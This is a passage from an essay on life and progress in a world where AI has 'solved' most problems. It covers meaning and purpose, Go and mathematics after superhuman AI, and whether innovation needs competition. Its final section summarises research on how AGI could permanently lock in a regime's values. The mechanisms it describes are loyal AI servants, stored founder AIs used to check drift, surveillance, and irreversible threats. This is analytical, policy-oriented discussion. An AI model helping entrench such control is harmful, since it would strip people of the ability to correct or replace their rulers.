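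The last ring is for people who object that nobody needs them to reach the summit. It relies on what other people want. Suppose Ben cares about Ann, and she wants him to climb Everest himself. No machine can do that for him. Alexander imagines Ann pledging to be sad unless Ben succeeds, and finds this a little gimmicky. Ben could also avoid the climb by asking her to stop minding, if people can edit their own feelings. Ann's wish gives him a solid purpose only if she has some reason for it besides giving him something to do.

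Ordinary life has better examples of things people would still have to do themselves. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, mentions a wedding speech. The couple want to know what their friend thinks of them, so a brilliant speech by a machine wouldn't give them what they want. Bostrom adds that people who sent robots to perform a ritual would not be keeping up the tradition. Alexander suggests a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. Only they can do that, and because she has died, she can't change her mind.

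Bostrom calls reasons like these quiet values and compares them to the stars, which daylight hides until sunset. He thinks people would notice these values once they had dealt with war, disease and rent, and would be right to give them more weight. That seems plausible for people who already value tradition. It offers little to a nurse who wants to help patients who would be worse off without her, since she could do that only if somebody fell ill and no machine could help. Like Yudkowsky's cancer researcher, she should probably be glad to lose that role.

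None of the rings requires anything new to the world. A family that kept the same feast for ten thousand years would have as much of this kind of purpose at the end as at the start. The settled towns might even sustain it better than the restless civilisation, where each generation would struggle to recognise what its grandparents wanted it to continue.

### Whether a meaningful life has to produce value

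Bostrom tests his utopia against the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. According to Hammerton's review, Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Chace adds that it should be original and improve over time. If human effort is redundant in a solved world, people there seem unable to produce value, so their lives would lack something Metz requires.

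Bostrom replies that people in a solved world could still love and appreciate the good, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have. He asks why that wouldn't be enough. In his theory, a life has meaning if it has an "encompassing transcendental purpose", one that takes up much of the person's life and comes from beyond everyday concerns. A person could have such a purpose without producing anything.

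Redundant people might not fail Metz's test anyway. Suppose two lifeguards see a boy drowning and the nearer one pulls him out. The boy would have lived either way, because the other lifeguard would have rescued him just as well, but the first one still saved him. If that counts as producing value, so does cooking dinner for friends in a solved world, even though a machine could have cooked it. The cook fails only if the test requires him to leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. Parents are in a harder position, because a machine would have raised their child better and the child is worse off as a result.

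Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one good against another. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but whether they do depends on how the two goods combine. Suppose a good life today scores 5 for pleasure and 6 for meaning, and a life in the solved world scores 50 and 0.5. If we add the scores, the solved world is better, by 50.5 to 11. If each good is worth having only in proportion to the other, we should multiply them, and then today's life is better, by 30 to 25. Bostrom could reject multiplying, but he needs an argument for that.

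### Complete knowledge and changing values

Alexander doubts that sport would survive if people understood everything about it. If a computer could predict from a woman's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in a year, the few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training programme, and one would lose because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral. Team games would survive longer, since the computer might only be able to give one side a 78.6% chance of winning. But if people could also redesign their bodies, it would be hard to say which advantages were unfair.

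This objection is stronger against contests than against effort. Most people who run a marathon know they won't win, and many could predict their time to within a few minutes, but running it still takes effort.

Religion is one of Bostrom's main examples of a purpose that machines can't take over, but Alexander thinks complete knowledge would threaten that too. If people became clever enough to work out which religion was true, going to church might feel like paying taxes. He also asks how they could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they could edit out their faults. Aquinas considered part of this problem. He thought the blessed no longer have faith, because they can see God, but that they still love him. So praise and thanks could survive in a solved world even without requests and confessions.

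Alexander's favourite idea in the book, which Bostrom barely develops, is to have zones where utopia doesn't apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changed her mind and screamed for help, and suggests that settling such questions would at least give people some politics to do. Although the danger would be real, nobody would have to enter the zone, so the climber would still be playing a game by Suits's definition.

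Robin Hanson raises a different doubt in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that creatures far more capable than us will probably run any such future, and that even creatures like us would not keep the values of today's Western academics. He points out that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many people in the past cared about a great deal.

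Hanson may well be right about what will happen, but Bostrom's question still matters because people choosing which future to aim for have to use the values they have now. Hanson's point does make the rings less secure, since people who had never faced an urgent need might not care about their ancestors' wishes. But the same change in values could also remove the problem the rings were meant to solve. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and people who grew up with that attitude might not miss having a purpose.

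### Go after AlphaGo

Go players already know what it is like for machines to be better at their favourite game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Although Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one there would be an opponent nobody could defeat, most other professionals kept playing.

Professional Go players also got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move out of 100 by comparing it with the program's choice. If KataGo's move would have given a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gave 52%, the score was 97. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years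 and then rose sharply.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game on record. After AlphaGo, this move began to come earlier, even though one would expect it to come later as records accumulate. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, novel moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09, so players lost little by trying new moves.

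Two results suggest that the players didn't improve only by memorising the program's moves. Quality also rose among the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of moves 21 to 50 rose, though nearly every game has left all known sequences by then. But players did copy a good deal. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, found that after 2016 professionals matched the AI's preferred moves much more often in the first 50 moves.

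The burst of novelty may not have lasted. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. Variety was at its lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when the new programs arrived. The yearly rate of change jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its earlier level. Players could still be inventing new moves later in the game, since the study covered only the first two. Even so, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites this longer record as a warning against treating a short burst of novelty as a lasting change. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players used a narrower range of openings as they gained experience with AI feedback.

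Professional Go players now keep more of the board unsettled at once than they did before AlphaGo, and this change does seem to have lasted. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found it in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* by measuring how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on each other. The rise began after 2008, however, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause.

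In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, beat the AI KataGo by two games to one with a head start worth about 18 points. In *Go Lives*, the American teacher Nate Morse discusses the match with Lantz. Morse thinks the worst way to approach Go is as an "answer sheet", and that people enjoy it when they treat it as something two players explore together. He also complains that many people use AI to cheat online. This complaint makes sense only if players want their opponents to find the moves themselves. Bostrom builds the same sort of limit on means into artificial purpose.

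Go was a game from the start, though, and its professionals chose to devote their lives to it. They also keep many things that a solved world would remove. Nobody has solved Go, and Morse says an expert can still find mistakes in KataGo. Players need years of study to become strong and cannot get the skill from a brain edit. The best players win money, and after a tournament they go home to children who need them. Their example shows that people can love a pursuit in which they are redundant when the rest of their lives is full of needs, but not how they would feel if they were redundant at everything.

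### Mathematics after the machines

Mathematics is a harder test, because people want theorems for more than the pleasure of proving them. Machines have recently become very good at mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, had published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

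William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics was human understanding. No machine was close to competing with him then, which counts against the cynical view that the mathematicians changed their goal once machines began to reach the old one. If he was right, mathematicians would still have work to do after a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, because they would have to work through the proof to understand why the hypothesis is true, rather than just know that it is.

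Unlike Go tournaments, mathematics allows help from machines. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. The argument is now about who gets credit. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Readers can understand a proof equally well whoever wrote it, so the dispute suggests that many mathematicians care about making discoveries themselves, as well as understanding them.

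A solved world would also remove the need to work for understanding. Today a mathematician has to study for years before she can follow a difficult proof, and no machine can do the studying for her. Bostrom's brain editing could give her the same understanding overnight. She could refuse it and work through the proof with a pencil, but she would then be doing what Suits's house-builder does, and she would have to enjoy it knowing that even she didn't need to do it that way.

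## Whether innovation needs competition

The Fields Medalists objected to companies racing each other to solve famous problems, but without the race some of those problems might still be open. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, made a similar point about countries, writing that the progress of knowledge in Europe was "accelerated by the emulation of so many active rivals" (quoted by the economic historian Joel Mokyr in a VoxEU column). If innovation depends on rivalry, a unified and well-coordinated world would stagnate, even if its rulers wanted an open-ended future.

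Rivalry could produce new things in three ways. It pushes people to improve, because those who don't will lose customers, matches or wars. It leads to many independent attempts at a problem, so one group's mistake doesn't hold up the others. And it keeps any single authority from forbidding an idea everywhere. These effects usually occur together, but they can occur separately. Firms that copy each other's every move are under pressure to improve, but they make only one attempt between them. Independent attempts can also happen without that pressure, as when two monasteries work on the same problem without knowing of each other.

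### A divided continent

Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks Europe's political divisions helped it innovate. Its rulers competed for the best thinkers and craftsmen, and struggled to suppress ideas because their authors could go elsewhere. When Galileo could not publish in Italy, printers in Strasbourg and Leiden brought out his books. Spinoza's Amsterdam publisher put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

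Suppose every ruler has a 90% chance of suppressing a certain new idea. Gibbon counted fifteen kingdoms and sizeable republics in Europe. If each decided separately, the chance that all fifteen would suppress the idea would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. But if they all took their orders from the same church, the chance would be 90%, the same as under a single emperor.

Mokyr acknowledges that India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history and had no industrial revolution. He answers that Europe needed a kind of unity as well as divided rulers, and that its thinkers had this unity in a large shared market for their ideas. Writing a book on astronomy takes the same work however many people read it. If one person in 50,000 wants the book, it has 40 readers in a state of two million people and 1,600 on a continent of 80 million. European scholars could reach the whole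 continent because they wrote in Latin, exchanged letters, and thought of themselves as citizens of a "Republic of Letters".

The historian Walter Scheidel puts more weight on the divisions in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20%, whereas China was repeatedly reunited. Scheidel argues that the most important precondition of modern economic growth was that no empire like Rome's returned to Europe. Other historians credit overseas trade, science or representative institutions, but he thinks each of these depended on Europe staying divided. According to a review in Reason, Scheidel thinks competition gave people the room and the incentive to experiment, and made it harder for elites to stop them.

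Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models and has worked with Scheidel, is sympathetic but raises two difficulties in his review, *The Great Escape* (2020). The contrast with China is less stark than historians often make it, since China spent about three centuries divided after the Han dynasty fell, and both the Carolingians and Napoleon united large parts of Europe. The more serious difficulty is that Europe was unusual in many ways, and nobody can tell from a single case which of them mattered. For example, England had plenty of coal, and the Atlantic was easier to cross than the Pacific.

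Turchin therefore looks for the same pattern elsewhere. When China was divided before its unification in 221 BC, its thinkers developed Confucianism, Taoism and many other schools. Chinese gunpowder weapons improved rapidly while the country was divided and hardly at all while it was united. Classical Greece and medieval northern Italy were also clusters of competing states. The gunpowder example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a united country at peace has less need for new weapons. The schools of philosophy are better evidence, since many of their ideas had no military use.

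Turchin also distinguishes two ways competition changes states. Some disappear, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century. Perhaps more often, states copy what works for their neighbours, such as a better cannon or a new way of drilling soldiers. A state can copy any neighbour that does things differently, even one that poses no threat, although fear probably made European states copy faster.

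Europe's fragmentation also brought frequent war. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr says that between 1500 and 2000 Europe had only 60 or 70 years without a major conflict, defined as one that killed over a thousand people a year. He calls fragmentation a "knife-edge problem", because the competition that followed the launch of Sputnik was good for science and the competition that led to August 1914 was a disaster. Scheidel agrees in Rorotoko's *Escape from Rome* (2020) that fragmentation "caused a lot of suffering", within Europe and around the world.

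Mokyr's lecture also lists the conditions that matter most for new knowledge: rewards for original people, an open market for ideas that nobody dominates, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too weak. Rival states are not on the list. A world government could provide all four conditions if it chose to, although people who fell out with it would have nowhere else to go.

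Mokyr also describes a source of innovation that doesn't depend on competition. After Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, inventors built vacuum pumps and then steam engines, and scientists who wanted to understand steam engines developed thermodynamics. New tools reveal new facts, and those facts make further tools possible. Mokyr thinks this loop may never reach a steady state. If he is right, curious people with good instruments could keep making discoveries for a very long time under a single government that allowed them to.

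### Competition as a way of finding out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that competition is valuable because of what we don't know. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, he pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a race or offer a prize for poetry if we knew in advance who would win. Similarly, nobody knows beforehand which goods people will want or who can make them most cheaply. Firms find out by trying, and many are disappointed. Hayek complained that economists' models of "perfect competition" assume that everyone already knows these facts, and so describe a situation in which firms have nothing left to find out by competing.

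Hayek concluded from this that we can't measure how well competition helps us discover things in the cases where we need it, because we would have to know already what there was to discover. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and he thought history gave strong evidence that those relying on competition do better. He added that science is in the same position, since nobody can prove scientifically that its methods are the best.

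Hayek's argument would not be convincing if people already knew everything relevant, and neither would Popper's case for piecemeal reform. But Hayek also thought central planning was difficult because much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities. They couldn't write this ability down for a planner, and they use it only when prices indicate where to look.

This argument supports competition between bakers rather than between states. The bakers in a town already compete under one set of laws, and a world government could let them keep competing. So anyone who claims that a unified world would stagnate has to explain which competitors would disappear.

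More competition isn't always better, either. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms on the London stock market, in seventeen industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. They measured competition, c, as 1 minus the average profit margin in an industry, after allowing for the cost of capital. At c = 1, firms would make no profit at all. Once the researchers had allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year, the number of patents was proportional to

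exp(387.46c − 204.55c²)

This curve is shaped like an upside-down U and peaks at a c of about 0.947, a profit margin of a little over 5%. According to the curve, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 64% as many patents as it would at the peak, and one with no profit about 56%.

Aghion and colleagues explain the shape by what a firm would gain from innovating. If two firms with equally good technology each earn 10, and either would earn 30 by getting ahead, then getting ahead is worth 20. If tougher competition reduces these profits to 2 and 28, getting ahead is worth 26, so both firms try harder. But a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing would then gain only 2 by catching up, instead of 10, so it may give up. More competition increases innovation when competition is mild, because firms in most industries are then level with each other. When competition is fierce, most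 industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition reduces innovation.

Later research is mixed. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) conclude that the upside-down U has "held up reasonably well", though Griffith is not neutral, since she was one of Aghion's co-authors. They cite supporting results from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa. But a study of American firms found that innovation fell as competition rose, and a Spanish study found the opposite. Griffith and Van Reenen think that, on average, competition helps innovation more than it hurts.

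A reanalysis of the original British data was less favourable. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, an entry in a database of replications, records its finding that the upside-down U does not hold. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, the reanalysis found that competition went with more innovation before 1982, when the United States set up a new court for patent appeals, and made no difference afterwards. (The researchers had counted American patents, so the court could have affected the results.)

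Studies of individual events also disagree. Innovation increased after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but a study of American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating, perhaps because their members had more money for research. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) found that patents granted just after a merger between competitors were worth 2.8% more on average to other firms in the industry. That result concerns the reward for inventing, so it doesn't show that firms went on to invent more.

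To check that competition was affecting innovation and not the other way round, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that governments had caused through Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and the decisions of Britain's monopolies commission. A single authority can therefore create rivalry among firms as well as suppress it, and a world government could do the same.

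### Groups that meet occasionally

Independent attempts may be valuable even when nobody is competing. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students in Montpellier to play a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 tries at making a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. One of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

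In half of the 24 groups, all six players saw each other's results after every try. In the other half, the players worked in three separate pairs for the first 36 tries. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three tries before returning to their own.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

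All seven of the partly connected groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If connection made no difference, a split as uneven as seven to none would happen only about one time in 200.

The fully connected groups led at first because everyone copied the best remedy as soon as somebody found it. But copying put all six players on the same path. Once they had a good remedy, switching to the other path would have lowered their scores for a while, so they didn't switch. On average, they made their best remedy after only 35 tries.

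Separation didn't always work. In three of the twelve groups, all three pairs chose the same path, which would happen a quarter of the time if each pair chose at random. In two others, the pairs started on different paths, but some abandoned theirs after seeing another pair do better.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress would require both paths. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like their game, because inventions build on earlier ones. But they acknowledge that small, isolated groups in the real world tend to lose skills, so the best arrangement is probably somewhere between isolation and full contact.

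The result may still be compatible with Mokyr's praise for a shared market in ideas, because ideas moved through early modern Europe slowly and met resistance. When William Harvey announced that blood circulates, the medical schools condemned the idea before they accepted it. Europe was perhaps closer to the partly connected groups, while a world in which everyone hears of every success within a day may be closer to the fully connected ones.

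The players in Derex and Boyd's experiment were not rivals, since each earned money for their own score and lost nothing when somebody else did well. The experimenters also acted as a central planner, creating the separation by deciding who could see what. A coordinated world could do the same by paying several institutes to work on a problem for ten years without comparing notes. This would need patience, because a government that judged the institutes by their early results would probably tell them all to copy the leader.

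### Evolution inside computers

Computer scientists have tested the effect of pressure more directly by evolving programs. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method breeds from the robots that finish nearest the exit, so it favours robots that drive into dead ends close to the exit. Lehman and Stanley also tried "novelty search", which ignores the exit and breeds from robots that finish far from where earlier ones finished. In the harder of their two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the usual method.

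Novelty search worked because the maze's outer walls limited where the robots could go. Once robots had finished in all the dead ends, the only new places were further along the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit either. A civilisation that rewarded difference for its own sake might have the same problem.

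In *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013), Lehman and Stanley simulated evolution without pressure to adapt. Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce new kinds of offspring. The simulated lineages drifted at random, but the more evolvable ones drifted further and were more likely to find empty niches. Their descendants filled those niches, so average evolvability rose even though no organism had to outcompete another. Lenski's bacteria, which kept improving in unchanging conditions, are a less clear example of innovation without competition because they were competing with each other for glucose.

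More recent systems use language models to rewrite programs and keep the best versions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found better ways to multiply matrices, design chips and schedule computing jobs. Its programs had to score well but had no opponents. Its design borrows from "island" models, in which partly separate populations evolve side by side, rather like the pairs of students in Montpellier.

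Opponents make a difference, but they don't necessarily increase variety. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs to play Core War, a game in which programs share one simulated computer and try to make each other crash. They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Between them, these programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the opponents, but a typical one managed only 27.9%. The researchers then ran 96 longer contests from different starting programs. In these contests, each new program had to beat the champions of earlier rounds.

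Over the rounds, the champions became better at beating or tying with human-written programs they had never faced. Champions from different runs also increasingly did well and badly against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Competition had pushed them towards one general-purpose way of fighting. This convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers pooled many runs, and they estimated that the programs would need an enormous number of rounds to converge completely.

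Competition against only the most recent rivals can produce continual change without progress. When each program had to beat only the previous champion, the results often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Making programs face up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

Even this contest depended on protecting some programs from competition. Kumar and colleagues grouped programs by how much memory they used and how many processes they ran, and each program competed for survival only within its group. This preserved weak but unusual programs that might later lead to strong ones. Putting all the programs in a single group produced worse results, especially in later rounds.

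### When everyone wants the same life

MacAskill suggests in his replies to critics of the Saturation View that variety may need coordination. He imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible. If they all discover that the same life is best, they will all choose it, and the world will become uniform even though nobody wanted that. He calls variety a "moral public good" because everyone who values it benefits when somebody else provides it.

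Suppose there are 1,000 groups. The best way of life is worth 10 to a group and the alternatives are worth 9.9. Every group also cares a little about variety, so each additional way of life is worth 0.001 to each of them. A group that gives up the best life loses 0.1 and gets back only 0.001, so none will do it alone. But if they all agree to live differently from one another, each ends up with about 10.9. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, because any one group could gain by returning to the best life while the others kept the agreement.

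This argument works only for people who already value variety. It also assumes that one life is best for nearly everybody. If people differ enough in what suits them, they will choose different lives without any agreement to do so. But where MacAskill's assumptions hold, competition could push even more people into the same way of life. If one way of life helped groups gain more land or raise more children, other groups might have to adopt it or dwindle, including those that preferred to stay different.

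### Rivals and independence

Independent attempts don't require competition. The pairs in Montpellier did well because they couldn't see each other's work for a while, and a central authority can arrange that. It may even keep groups separate better than competition does, since competitors have good reason to watch and copy each other.

Pressure to improve sometimes requires rivals. A program becomes good at fighting unfamiliar opponents by fighting, and closely matched firms work harder to innovate when competition threatens their profits. But the rivals can all operate under one government, as Aghion's British firms did, and they need not be able to destroy each other. For some problems, such as Lehman and Stanley's maze, constant pressure to get closer to the goal makes it harder to reach.

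Without rival states, it is much harder to ensure that nobody can ban an idea everywhere. Galileo's readers didn't have to rely on a promise of tolerance, because the Inquisition had no power in Leiden. Under a world government, readers would have to rely on such a promise, even if the government kept it for centuries. As Popper warned, rulers are most tempted to suppress criticism of themselves. To give heretics the safety that Leiden offered, a unified world would need places that its central authority could not overrule. These places wouldn't have to compete with the centre or with each other, but they would need the independence that rival states have. Whether they could keep it would depend on how people designed the world's lasting order, and especially on whether later rulers could change the design.

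## What a locked-in singleton would give up

Founders have rarely been able to stop later rulers from changing what they built. Hitler's Reich lasted twelve years, though he wanted it to last a thousand. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman trace such failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all four causes. An institution could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim this is feasible but don't claim that anybody will do it.

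### How rulers could make their values permanent

Rulers who want their values to last must first record them in enough detail. A written text isn't enough, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of embryo research. A stored digital mind could answer such questions, whether it was a copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years learning the founders' views. Comparing several copies could also keep the record from decaying. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at any given point, and the errors are independent. A majority vote among three copies would then be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among eleven about once in 2.3 billion. With copies on several continents, and later on several planets, the record would survive any local disaster.

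Rulers also need servants who stay loyal, but an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, which might change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest checking it against an unaltered copy from the time of the founding. When a hard case came up, officials could start the copy, explain what had happened since, and ask for a ruling. They could also start several copies, brief each one differently, and let them argue. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

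Finally, rulers need to be safe from rivals. If one institution already dominated the world, it could build enough loyal machines to watch everybody else and stop them from arming. Bostrom likewise thinks that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, though not necessarily by conquest. People might all come to accept the same values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favor each other.

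Some of the lock-in mechanisms MacAskill describes don't require a world ruler. Parents and companies could design new minds to share the values of their time. People could edit themselves so that they could never doubt their religion or their political party. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that a country might use AI to make threats it could not take back, such as a promise to retaliate even if doing so would also hurt its own people.

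Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty-seven such stages would last more than a billion years. The regime would have about a 76% chance of surviving them all if each stage carried a 1% risk of failure, but only about a 6% chance if each carried a 10% risk. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, the rulers would have to halve the yearly risk each time just to keep the risk per stage at 1%.

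### Whether permanence is feasible

Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of this argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says that immortality doesn't keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change. He adds that software rots even though it doesn't age. He also doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate compartment that learning couldn't affect, and he expects any power that ruled Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

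Storing the founders' original AI is a partial answer. Software often stops working because everything around it changes while it stays the same, and the stored AI would have this problem too. Before it could judge a case, somebody would have to explain a million years of history to it, and whoever wrote the explanation could influence the verdict. Briefing several copies differently would expose some of this influence, but not a bias that all the briefings shared.

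Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability in a society that stays on Earth for millions of years. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more hesitant. He has argued that this century could be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case.

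An army of obedient machines may do more to lock in a dictatorship than a leader who never ages. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, and an army that could never turn against them would remove one of the main ones.

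Learning is the hardest threat to a singleton's stability to remove. If careful moral thought leads everyone to similar conclusions, institutions that keep doing philosophy will end up with similar values, wherever they began. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that only an institution that refused some kinds of inquiry could then keep values that inquiry would overturn. They also think stability would be easiest for a civilisation willing to give up technological progress, since its AIs would have little left to learn. Rulers who want permanence above all therefore have a reason to restrict learning, and very cautious rulers might forbid any reasoning that could change their values.

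### Four permanent orders

What people would lose depends on what the rulers made permanent.

| What is permanent | What stays free | How far the complaint about stagnation applies |
|---|---|---|
| One best experience, repeated everywhere | Only the upkeep of the machines | Almost completely |
| A constitution | How people live, and what they make and believe | Mainly to politics |
| A set of values that includes discovery | Institutions, activities and experiences | Hardly at all |
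| A procedure for revising values | Everything else, including the values | Only if people choose to stop changing |

If the world only repeated one experience, people who value variety, discovery or growth for its own sake would lose nearly everything they care about.

A permanent constitution could leave people much freer. If it provided for an elected parliament, independent courts and a right to leave any community, people could found monasteries, invent new arts or redesign their senses. But nobody could try governing the world without a parliament, however much they had learned about the alternatives. The constitution would also be more rigid than any we know, because a court that could consult the founders' own minds would have less room to reinterpret the text. American judges have applied eighteenth-century phrases to telephones and aeroplanes, and have sometimes changed their minds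 about what those phrases mean.

A permanent commitment to discovery might produce the most restless civilisation. Its people would have to change their institutions whenever the old ones got in the way of new knowledge. William Godwin's rule of justice was permanent in this way, and he thought it would keep people improving without limit. Someone who dreads stagnation would have little to object to except the unchanging aim. Such a civilisation would be hard to build, though, because the more its people and machines learned, the harder it would be to keep their values fixed.

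A singleton could make a procedure permanent and still leave its aim open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

The civilisation devoted to discovery has a more serious problem. It still makes discoveries, but it has lost the ability to correct its values, even when it finds evidence that they are wrong. Suppose its founders valued knowledge and human happiness but gave no weight to the suffering of simulated minds. Its scientists run billions of experiments on such minds and eventually prove that these minds suffer terribly. They publish and celebrate the discovery, then continue the experiments, because their values give them no reason to stop. If the civilisation's rulers also restricted moral philosophy to keep its values from drifting,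 it might not even look for evidence that those values were wrong.

The founders could make such a mistake without being stupid or cruel. Aristotle loved inquiry and also defended slavery. If his generation had been able to make its values permanent, the resulting society might have excelled at biology and kept slaves forever.

Locking in values could be a mistake even if there are no moral truths. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill says we can also understand the best values as those a person would hold after ideal reflection. Permanent values might then be a mistake by the founders' own standards. This wouldn't persuade founders who don't care what they would think after reflection, but most people care whether they have overlooked something.

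Bostrom explains why a mistake is more dangerous in a singleton than in an ordinary state. When a state adopts a ruinous system, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and successful foreign societies may inspire reformers. A bad singleton lacks these checks because it has no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger, but they could correct its mistakes only if it let them.

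### When waiting is worth the cost

A small example shows how sure people would need to be before making their values permanent. Suppose a future guided by the right values is worth 100, and one guided by the wrong values is worth 20. A world government can make its present values permanent today, or it can wait while people examine them, at a cost of 2. Let p be the chance that its present values are right, and q the chance that waiting would correct them if they are wrong. Adopting them now is worth

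100p + 20(1 − p)

and waiting is worth

100p + (1 − p)[100q + 20(1 − q)] − 2

Waiting is better whenever (1 − p)q is greater than 0.025.

| Chance that present values are right | Waiting is better if its chance of correcting wrong values is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 97.5% or more | Adopting now is at least as good |

A government that was 60% sure of its values, and thought waiting had an even chance of correcting any mistake, should wait, because the expected value of waiting is 82, compared with 68 for locking in its values now. The assumed loss of 2 from waiting may be too high for a civilisation that could last a very long time. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion years, and people could live well in the meantime.

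The example assumes, however, that waiting never makes good values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk. If we had reached unusually good values by luck, another thousand years of change might take us back towards the average. MacAskill answered that good arguments do influence what people believe, though he thinks their influence is weak.

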